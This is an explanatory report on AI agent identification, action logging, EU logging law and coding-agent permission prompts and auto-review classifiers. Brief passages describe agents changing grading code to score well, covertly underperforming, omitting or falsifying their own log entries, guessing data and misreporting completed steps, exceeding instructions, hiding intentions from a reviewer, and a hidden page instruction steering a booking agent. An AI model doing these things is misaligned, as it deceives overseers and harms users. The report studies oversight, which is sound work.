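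Comet's string is therefore less unusual than Amazon suggests in its complaint. Compatibility explains why the string mentions Chrome, but not why it leaves out the agent, since a developer can keep the familiar names and add one that identifies the agent. Amazon does this with its own web crawler, whose string contains both "Chrome" and "Amazonbot".

Anyone can also send a false name, such as "Amazonbot", because the string is only text. Amazon publishes the network addresses that its crawler uses, so a website can reject any supposed Amazonbot that comes from elsewhere. This check doesn't work for Comet, whose requests come from its users' own internet connections.

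A robots.txt file depends on these names. It is a public file in which a website's owner lists automated visitors and the pages they should avoid. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the agent that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. Such a rule takes two lines:

```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

The slash means the whole site. A well-behaved agent reads the file first, finds its name and leaves. But the file can't stop an agent that ignores it, and eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the rule isn't legally binding. The owner can tell all automated visitors to stay away, including those it can't name, but this also turns away the search engines that bring it customers unless it lists them as exceptions.

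### Signed requests

A cryptographic signature makes a name hard to forge. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on a method called Web Bot Auth. Suppose a company called Helper runs a shopping agent:

1. Helper creates two linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
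2. At noon, the agent requests a page from a kettle shop. It attaches Helper's name, the time, an expiry time of 12:01 and a signature. It calculates the signature from those details and the shop's web address, using the private key.
3. The shop looks up Helper's public key and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the signature matches and hasn't expired, the shop knows that the request came from someone who holds Helper's private key. It can then send the page, limit what the agent may do, or refuse.

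An impostor who writes "Helper" in a request can't produce a valid signature without Helper's private key. An impostor who copies a signed request can't use it at another shop, because the signature covers the first shop's address. The copy also stops working after 12:01. To prevent reuse within that minute, Helper can include a number that the shop accepts only once.

OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, checks such signatures for its customers, and Visa has built on the same method for agents that make payments. Amazon, which wants this kind of identification from Perplexity, offers signing through its cloud-computing division to customers who run agents in its hosted browser.

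Signing is simpler for an agent that runs on its developer's servers than for one that runs on the user's device, as Perplexity's Comet does. If Perplexity put the same private key inside every copy of Comet, somebody would soon extract it and use it to sign their own requests. Perplexity could instead sign each request on its servers, which would slow the agent down, or give every installation its own key, which could let websites recognise the same user from one visit to the next.

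A valid signature shows the shop which company is behind the agent, but not whether the agent is following its user's wishes or an attacker's hidden instruction. An unsigned visitor could be a person or an agent whose developer prefers not to sign.

### Whether honesty pays

Developers have a reason not to sign, because websites can make rules against agents that identify themselves, as Amazon has done with ChatGPT-User. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents.

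A simple calculation shows when hiding is worthwhile. Let a successful shopping trip be worth 1 to the user. A hidden agent succeeds unless the site catches it, which happens with probability d. Being caught costs the user an additional L, for instance because Amazon suspends their account. On average, hiding is worth

(1 − d) − d × L

Suppose d is 10% and L is 3. Hiding is then worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so an honest agent serves its user better only if websites admit it on more than 60% of its visits. If websites turn away every agent that identifies itself, being honest is worth 0, and hiding is better as long as the chance of being caught is below 25%.

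The developer decides whether the agent hides. If only the user suffers when Amazon suspends an account, L is close to zero for the developer and hiding is worth 0.9. Websites would then have to admit honest agents on at least 90% of trips to make them as attractive to build as hidden ones.

These numbers are invented, and hiding has both worked and failed in practice. Perplexity got past Amazon's block within a day, but Amazon recognised and blocked Muse even though Muse gave no name. Better detection would make hiding less attractive. Rijo reports that Google has begun testing a cryptographic way for Chrome to prove that a person is using it. If most people could do that, an agent that couldn't would stand out. But Educated Guesswork objects to similar schemes because websites could use them to stop people from running the software they choose. Someone with an unusual browser might then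 have trouble shopping even without an agent.

A site can also admit an agent and then try to manipulate it. Educated Guesswork describes a hypothetical hotel whose website contains a hidden instruction to book a big suite for a customer who asked for the cheapest room. If the hotel hides this in an ordinary page, a human visitor might find it and complain. If agents identify themselves, the hotel could send the instruction only to them, and human visitors would not see it.

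### What each side could reasonably ask for

Websites have legitimate reasons to want to know when an agent is visiting, but few of these reasons justify a ban.

| The website's interest | How identification helps | A response short of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The site can trace a hijacked agent to its developer | Suspend that agent until its developer fixes the fault |
| Load | The site can count the pages each agent requests | Limit pages per minute |
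| Advertising | The site can avoid charging advertisers for views by software | Charge a fee for purchases by agents |
| Fraud | The site can tell an agent's odd behaviour from a thief's | Ask the customer to confirm large orders |

Publishers have similar worries. Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, supported Amazon in the appeal, according to PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* (2026). Its members earn part of their income from advertising and subscriptions, and an agent that reads an article for someone doesn't look at the ads.

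Users want to choose their own tools, and they benefit when those tools compete. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant, so when it refuses other companies' agents, it also keeps out competitors. Perplexity said that Amazon doesn't believe in people's "right to hire labor", according to Customer Experience Dive.

Agents, like websites, can put users' privacy at risk. Comet sends Perplexity screenshots that may show what a user is buying. On 30 November 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported a suit over whether the browser's setting for access to browsing history works. A signature on Comet's requests would let Amazon identify whose agent sent them, but it wouldn't protect the user's privacy from Perplexity.

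### Identification with equal treatment

Lawmakers could require agents to identify themselves and, in return, forbid websites from discriminating against them. A customer's agent would get the same products, prices and delivery terms as the customer would in person. Sites could still impose limits for reasons like those in the table, as long as the same limits applied to their own agents.

Each duty would make the other more workable. A duty to identify would give a dominant shop a list of competitors to block unless it also had to treat them equally. Equal treatment would be hard to enforce without identification, because a site could plausibly say that it had mistaken an honest agent for a fraudulent one. Together, the duties would also change the calculation above, because an agent that websites always admit on normal terms is worth 1 to its user, which is more than hiding is worth at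 any chance of being caught.

One objection is that a shop should be free to decide how it sells. Amazon spent billions of dollars on its store, according to Kaba, and advertising pays for part of it. A fee for agents could replace the lost advertising revenue, but somebody would have to check that it was fair. If Amazon earned 50 cents from the advertisements that a typical buyer sees, a 50-cent charge would be reasonable, while a $10 charge would effectively ban agents. A duty to admit agents is also easier to justify for a marketplace that shoppers can hardly avoid than for a small shop, which agents could overwhelm and whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

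Regulators would need a way to catch sites that treat identified agents unfairly. They could have a person and an agent look for the same product at the same moment, from similar accounts, and compare the prices. They would also need to test an agent that did not identify itself, to find out whether identification had caused any difference. Journalists and academics run similar tests, and the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage such work. A rule that made every agent identify itself would therefore need an exception for people running these tests.

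## Records of what AI agents have done

A shopping agent that identifies itself can still buy the wrong thing. The customer, the shop or a regulator may then want to know what it did and why. An action log is a record of an agent's inputs, decisions and actions that people can read afterwards. It doesn't interrupt anyone while the agent is working, but a detailed log can expose a great deal about the person the agent works for.

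### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to find out who is using agents, where, how and why. All three rely mainly on the company that runs an agent for its users, because the agent's inputs and outputs pass through that company's systems.

| | Who collects the information | Who sees it | Less intrusive version | More informative version |
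|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The company attaches it to the agent's messages or payments | The bank, website or person on the other side | A sign that some AI agent is involved | A unique number linked to the user and to the agent's goal and permissions |
| Real-time monitoring | Software at the company, or at a website the agent visits, checks each action | The company or website, and the user or the authorities if something looks wrong | Checks for clear breaches, such as a payment above a limit | Checks that combine the activity of many agents, for example to detect price-fixing |
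| Activity log | The company and the services the agent uses each store their own | Users, researchers and investigators, depending on the rules for access | Summaries, or a sample of actions | Every input and action in detail, kept for a long time |

Some shopping agents send signed web requests, which are one kind of identifier. If a bank learns only that an agent made a payment, it can apply extra checks. If the identifier can also be traced to the user and shows the agent's goal, an investigator can find out who is behind a series of scams, but the bank may also learn what an honest customer is trying to do.

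An agent can be monitored without storing a record of what it did. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app that deletes abusive messages without keeping a copy of every chat. At the time, some cloud companies let business customers use language models without logs, as long as software checked for abuse. Google's version still kept records for 72 hours.

Monitoring only catches problems that software can recognise at once. When an agent screens job applicants, each rejection may look reasonable, and a bias against some group may become visible only in months of records. Investigating this kind of harm requires detailed logs kept after the agent's task ends, and keeping such logs is the most intrusive option.

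Chan and colleagues would limit who can read the logs as well as what goes into them. A regulator might normally see only totals and have to show a compelling need to see a named person's records.

### Agents that people run themselves

People can also download an agent and run it on their own computer or a rented server, in which case no other company sees everything the agent does. The user has to add the identifier and keep the log, and someone planning fraud has no reason to do either.

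Chan and colleagues see two ways to reach these agents. Cloud companies could look for customers who run very large numbers of agents, since this uses a lot of computing power, and ask them for proof that they keep logs. Banks and websites could refuse agents that have no identifier. Neither method would reliably catch a single agent on a home computer that clicks through a website as a person would.

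Both methods would also give more power to companies that are already powerful. A few firms dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If banks accepted only agents from approved companies, people might have to use an agent that keeps excessive records or works badly in their language.

Chan and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including free identifiers from an independent body and a requirement limited to risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. They don't call for adopting any of these immediately. Such a requirement would exempt most hotel bookings, which seems proportionate because the sums are small and customers have their own reasons to keep a record.

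### A payment to the wrong hotel

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the Station Hotel in Ghent, but the agent pays the Station Hotel in Genk, another Belgian city. A useful log of this invented case might look like this:

| Entry | Time | What the log records | Private data it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:05 | Request: "Station Hotel, Ghent, 12 to 14 March, under €300. I have a hospital scan on the 13th." | Health, budget, travel dates |
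| 2 | 09:00:09 | Search on a booking site: "Station Hotel", 12 to 14 March, one guest | Travel dates, travelling alone |
| 3 | 09:00:11 | Results: Station Hotel, Genk, €240; Station Hotel, Ghent, €260 | Little by itself |
| 4 | 09:00:14 | Choice: Genk. Stated reason: matching name, lowest price | Little by itself |
| 5 | 09:00:20 | Approval screen: "Station Hotel, 12 to 14 March, €240". The user pressed "Approve" | Travel dates |
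| 6 | 09:00:24 | Payment: €240 to Station Hotel, Genk, by agent TA-71, card ending 4821 | Spending, part of a card number |
| 7 | 09:00:26 | Hotel's confirmation: booking 5583, guest's name and email address, free cancellation until 10 March | Identity, contact details, where the guest will sleep |
| 8 | 09:00:31 | Message to the user: "Your hotel is booked." | Little by itself |

The user, the hotel and an investigator each need different entries.

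| Who is asking | Question | Entries needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Was this my mistake, and can I get my money back? | 1, 5, 7 | The request named Ghent, but the approval screen left out the city. Cancellation is free until 10 March. |
| Hotel in Genk | Is this booking genuine, and where should a refund go? | 6, 7 | Agent TA-71 paid for booking 5583 with the card ending 4821. |
| Investigator | Where did the error start? | 1 to 6 | The agent left the city out of its search, then chose Genk although the right hotel was in the results. |

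The details in a log matter more than the number of entries. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an action that appears in a log from one that an investigator can reconstruct. If entry 2 recorded only that the agent had searched for hotels, nobody could tell whether the agent had left out the city or the booking site had ignored it.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent kept the rule. Suppose the agent may pay only after showing the user the hotel's name and city. If entry 5 recorded the approval but not the text on the screen, nobody could check the rule, however many other entries there were.

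*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers go further and record the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. It also recommends giving users a way to inspect what the agent did for them, which in this case could have let the user notice the word "Genk" well before the cancellation deadline.

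### Who should see which entries

The hotel has no reason to learn about the hospital scan, and the investigator doesn't need the guest's email address. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that encrypts each entry's contents by default, so its owner can reveal some entries and not others. The user could show entries 6 and 7 to the hotel and keep the rest private.

This helps less with entry 1, because the investigator needs the word "Ghent" and the scan is in the same message. Software can easily hide a card number that always appears in the same field, but people mention private matters anywhere in an ordinary request. Someone has to read the message, or trust a program to read it, before removing the sensitive part.

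Deleting old data conflicts less with keeping a record. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that permanently erases the private contents of old entries but keeps a record that each decision was made and what its outcome was. After the trip, the company could erase the request and the guest's details and still prove that the agent had made a payment and that the system had allowed it.

### What deployed agents show their users

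*The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives the best available counts of what deployed agents reveal. Besides the lack of disclosure in most agents, it found the following.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning, without a detailed record of the tools used | 6 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
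| Published identifier and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Identifier like Chrome's, sent from an ordinary home or local connection | 6 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |

These numbers describe public documentation, not what companies store on their servers. A developer may keep a full log even when its agent shows the user only a short summary. The researchers didn't test the agents, and only four developers gave them substantive comments. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell whether customers can monitor individual runs.

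*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the earlier edition, also found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about safety. The two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing them can't show whether developers have become more open.

Businesses seem to be adopting agents faster than they are learning to manage them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature system for governing them.

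Nian and colleagues cite more indirect evidence, a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. Nian and colleagues argue that such projects are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan didn't examine the projects' logs.

### What EU law will require

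The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The logging duties apply to providers, who offer these systems, and to deployers, who use them in their work.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Minimum time to keep logs |
|---|---|---|---|
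| 12 | Providers, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None stated |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs they control | Six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Keep the automatic logs they control, and monitor the system | Six months |

None of these duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for those duties. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

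The European Commission's *Article 12* page shows that the logs must help people to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. These systems must record:

- when each period of use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
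- the people who verified the result

Both retention periods are minimums. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that providers must keep logs for as long as the system's purpose requires, though other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Deployers must follow almost the same rule. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also report serious incidents, and must stop using a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk within the meaning of the Act.

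A hotel-booking agent would probably not count as high-risk, so these three articles wouldn't require anyone to keep the log in the example. They also don't entitle people to see logs about themselves. Job applicants must be told when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but the logs are mainly for companies and regulators.

### Standards that are still drafts

Technical standards will fill in much of the detail. The main European one is the draft prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which went out for comment in May 2026. Once the EU lists the finished standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

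The draft links how long a company keeps logs to the harm its system could cause. If the harm would be irreversible, the company must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and its cause. For some systems, this could be much longer than six months.

In October 2025, the European standards bodies adopted special measures to have standards for the Act ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). But the draft standard's planned publication date is now 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. The related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was further along and had reached its final draft by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

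*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs won't be enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. In the hotel booking, for example, the log records that the user pressed "Approve", but not whether they knew they were supposed to check the city.

### When the agent's software keeps its own log

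An agent's summary can be true and still hide a mistake. "Your hotel is booked" was true, but a user who read only that message would have learned on arrival that the hotel was in Genk. A detailed log avoids this problem, but the agent's own software usually writes it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that a faulty or hijacked agent can omit, change or invent entries.

Developers can link the entries so that later changes are detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If somebody changed the payment in entry 6 from €240 to €200, the entry's hash would no longer match the hash stored in entry 7.

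Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so *aiAuthZ* recommends storing the latest hash somewhere that person can't alter.

Tamper-evident records add little delay. Nian and colleagues report that one system took a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check an action and create a signed, linked record of it, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Even so, only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident records.

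A hash chain doesn't help if the software never wrote an entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain on the log that the agent's software kept about itself revealed none of them, whereas a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. This was a small test with deliberate errors, but the reason for the result applies more widely. If the software leaves out the approval screen and numbers the remaining entries in order, all the hashes still match.

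*Agent Flight Recorder* states that completeness is not one of its goals. The European draft standard defines integrity as both accuracy and completeness, so a signed log with a missing entry lacks integrity under that definition.

An independent record has to come from an outside party. In Figuera's proposal, each service that an agent contacts signs a receipt for what it received, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The hotel in Genk would sign a receipt for the booking, and the user could find it even if the agent's own log recorded a booking in Ghent. But the hotel would have to take part, and its receipt would cover only the booking, so the user would need another source to find out what the approval screen had shown.

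When a log is missing entirely, investigators may still be able to work out part of what happened. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical patterns in the text each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents working together, the method matched 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. This can help show which agent wrote which text, but not whether any agent broke a rule.

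### Finding the logs worth reading

A log helps only once somebody reads it, and by then the agent has already acted, for example by paying for a hotel. Chan warns in a blog post summarising *Visibility into AI Agents* that agents will probably produce a lot of data and that delays in acting on it could be harmful.

When there are too many logs to read, the simplest approach is to read a random sample. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 bookings a day and get 20 of them wrong. An employee who reads 100 random logs has only about an 18% chance of finding any of that day's errors. Over 30 days, the employee would find about six, which is enough to roughly estimate the error rate but wouldn't help most of the affected customers.

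Software can check every log, for example by comparing the city in the request with the city of the hotel. If it catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct bookings, it will flag about 116 logs a day, 16 of which contain errors. The employee reads slightly more than before but finds 16 errors a day instead of one every five days. But six out of seven flagged logs contain no error, which could lead to alert fatigue. Random checks remain useful because they can reveal kinds of error that the software wasn't programmed to look for.

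*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) mentions existing platforms that search and summarise large numbers of agents' records. It argues that people who test agents should read the logs even when the results are good, because some agents have got high scores by changing the code that graded them. A language model that summarises logs can leave things out, so an employee still needs to compare some of its summaries with the originals.

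### Work that an agent didn't do

Even a complete and accurate log shows only what an agent did, not how well it could have done the task. If an agent checks one booking site, finds a room for €260 and stops, its log can be complete and accurate without showing that another site had the same room for €220. "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that an AI model can do worse work than it is capable of without telling anyone.

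A list of expected steps would reveal some of these cases. The European draft standard counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so a company's system could record that the agent never compared prices. But the list would cover only steps that somebody thought of in advance, and it wouldn't reveal whether the agent completed them carelessly.

Comparing results is more informative. The company could give a sample of the same requests to another agent and see whether that agent finds cheaper rooms. The company could also check whether its own agent searches less thoroughly for some customers than for others. A consistent gap would be a reason to investigate, though the other agent might just be better at finding hotels.

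## Coding agents that ask permission and report their steps

An action log helps people investigate an agent's mistake afterward, but a coding agent can also ask permission before it acts. Coding agents are programs that write software by reading and editing a project's files and running commands. A bad command can delete somebody's work or publish a password. A developer who supervises a coding agent closely may get hundreds of approval requests in a day, so coding agents are a good test of whether more announcements lead to better supervision.

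### What the developer sees

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. It then shows a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve the action.

| Announcement | When it appears | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the agent edits anything | Approve it, change it or send it back |
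| Permission prompt | Before one action | Approve or refuse |
| Step-by-step output | While the agent works | Interrupt or redirect it |
| Notice of a blocked action | After software has stopped the action | Allow the agent to try again |
| Summary and list of changes | When the agent finishes | Review the work and undo it |
| Label on the code | When the developer shares the changes | Keep, edit or remove the label |

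GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, has an agent called Copilot, whose session log shows its reasoning and the tools it used (GitHub, *Managing agent sessions*). When Copilot hands part of a job to a helper agent, the log shows only what the helper is currently working on, but the developer can expand it to read the rest (GitHub, 2026).

### How often people refuse

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them.

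Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people stop dangerous commands. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

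The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers working on real projects may do better than 13.6%. But low stakes can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were low from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption.

Many people turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

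Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Of the interruptions, 32% were to supply missing information or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

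Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some must be rejecting plans because they prefer another approach, not to avert a danger. Still, people evidently read a plan for a whole job more carefully than a request to run one command.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have a longer history of alert fatigue. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites averages of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day in intensive care, and studies in which 86% to 99.5% of patient-monitor alarms were false. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms require staff to intervene to prevent or reverse a patient's deterioration.

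An alarm can be accurate and still need no action. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives the example of an alarm for a brief dip in a patient's oxygen level. Most permission prompts are similar, because they correctly report the command the agent is trying to run, but nobody needs to stop it.

Nurses report more fatigue when more of their alarms need no action. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, the average fatigue score was 27.6 among nurses who said less than 30% of alarms needed no action, and 35.4 among those who said more than 70% needed none. This was a survey at one point in time, so other differences between the nurses' jobs could explain part of the gap.

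*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes how hospital staff can come to respond late, widen the alarm limits to ranges that are unsafe for patients, and eventually silence the alarms. Users of coding agents do much the same when they write rules that allow almost any command and then turn the prompts off. The paper cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 237 deaths from neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004.

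Hospitals can also reduce alarms deliberately by adjusting the limits to each patient's condition. The study of alarm workload compared this approach with keeping the default settings. But a lower count alone doesn't show that patients are safer, because a nurse who widens every limit out of exasperation also gets fewer alarms. Somebody has to check that the alarms that no longer sound were unnecessary.

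### Two hundred prompts or ten

An example with invented numbers, except for the 93% approval rate, shows how much a shorter list of prompts might help. An agent takes 200 actions a day that need approval, and two of them are harmful. If the user sees all 200 prompts and approves 93% of them regardless of content, each harmful action has a 7% chance of being stopped. If the user sees only ten prompts, including the two for harmful actions, and pays enough attention to stop half of the harmful actions, that chance rises to 50%.

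| | 200 prompts | 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about harmful actions | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of stopping each harmful action | 7% | 50% |
| Harmful actions stopped per day | 0.14 | 1 |
| Harmless prompts to answer per day | 198 | 8 |

With ten prompts instead of 200, the user has far less to read and stops one harmful action a day instead of about one a week.

The shorter list can leave out some harmful actions and still be better. If it includes each harmful action with probability s, the user's chance of stopping that action is s × 50%, which is more than the longer list's 7% whenever s is above 14%. However, the user has no chance of stopping a harmful action that the list leaves out.

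The 50% figure is also uncertain. If it were 20%, the share of prompts that matter would be about the same as the share of alarms that matter in intensive care, where staff get alarm fatigue. Ten prompts a day are much easier to handle than hundreds of alarms per patient, but the user would still approve most of them and could slip back into approving them all.

### Letting software choose

Something has to pick the ten prompts, and coding agents increasingly leave this to a second AI model. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have started in auto mode by default, and newer versions of the program extend this to every plan. It handles each action as follows:

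1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, but sets aside any that would allow almost any command.
2. It lets the agent read files and make ordinary edits inside the project.
3. A separate model, called a classifier, reviews most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets a notice and can approve another attempt.
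5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that it let through. Adding the testers' reviews to auto mode would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

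Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the difference may partly reflect how risky their work was.

Auto mode did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic found that it missed 17% of them and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action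 carefully.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a second agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

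The sample shows that only three interruptions were left, but not whether they were the right ones. In tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not check what happens inside the sandbox, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent.

### Reporting only what cannot be undone

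A simpler rule is to ask only about irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took for business customers and other developers appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 200 actions would need to ask about one or two of them.

The software still has to recognise which actions these are, and the same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. Uploading code to a private project is routine, but uploading it to a public one may permanently expose a secret. Another common command, which returns a project to its last saved state, is harmless unless the project contains unsaved work, so Claude Code checks for unsaved work before the classifier judges the command.

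A rule that reports only unusual actions has a different weakness, because an agent that keeps making the same mistake makes it look normal.

Making actions easy to undo reduces the need to judge them beforehand. Programmers use version control, which stores earlier versions of their files, so they can reverse a bad edit. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files without asking each time, and the developer reviews all the changes afterwards. One report can then replace dozens of permission prompts, but it helps only if the developer notices what is wrong.

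### Whether people notice errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an error that automatic checks revealed, and in two it had an error that they missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

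People fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check the work.

| Step reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
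| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without going through all these steps. In one task, the agent's code for a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again didn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should then have been zero.

The message "All checks passed" was therefore accurate but gave people false confidence. Telling them that no check had included a refund would have been more useful. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest pointing out such untested requirements, but they didn't test the idea.

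An obvious failure may make people more careful, but not for long. People fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from just six people. Seeing how their first three solutions had performed may have had a more lasting effect, since the share of hidden errors fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could also explain some of that rise.

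More detailed reports don't necessarily help people notice an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of an agent that uses websites, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants could read every step and look at screenshots. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and guessed it, and only three people noticed. Another participant believed the agent's record that it had added three items to a food order, although the basket contained only two.

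The second study replaced the long record with summaries but kept the original available. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. But several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, and reasonable steps can still contain a wrong number.

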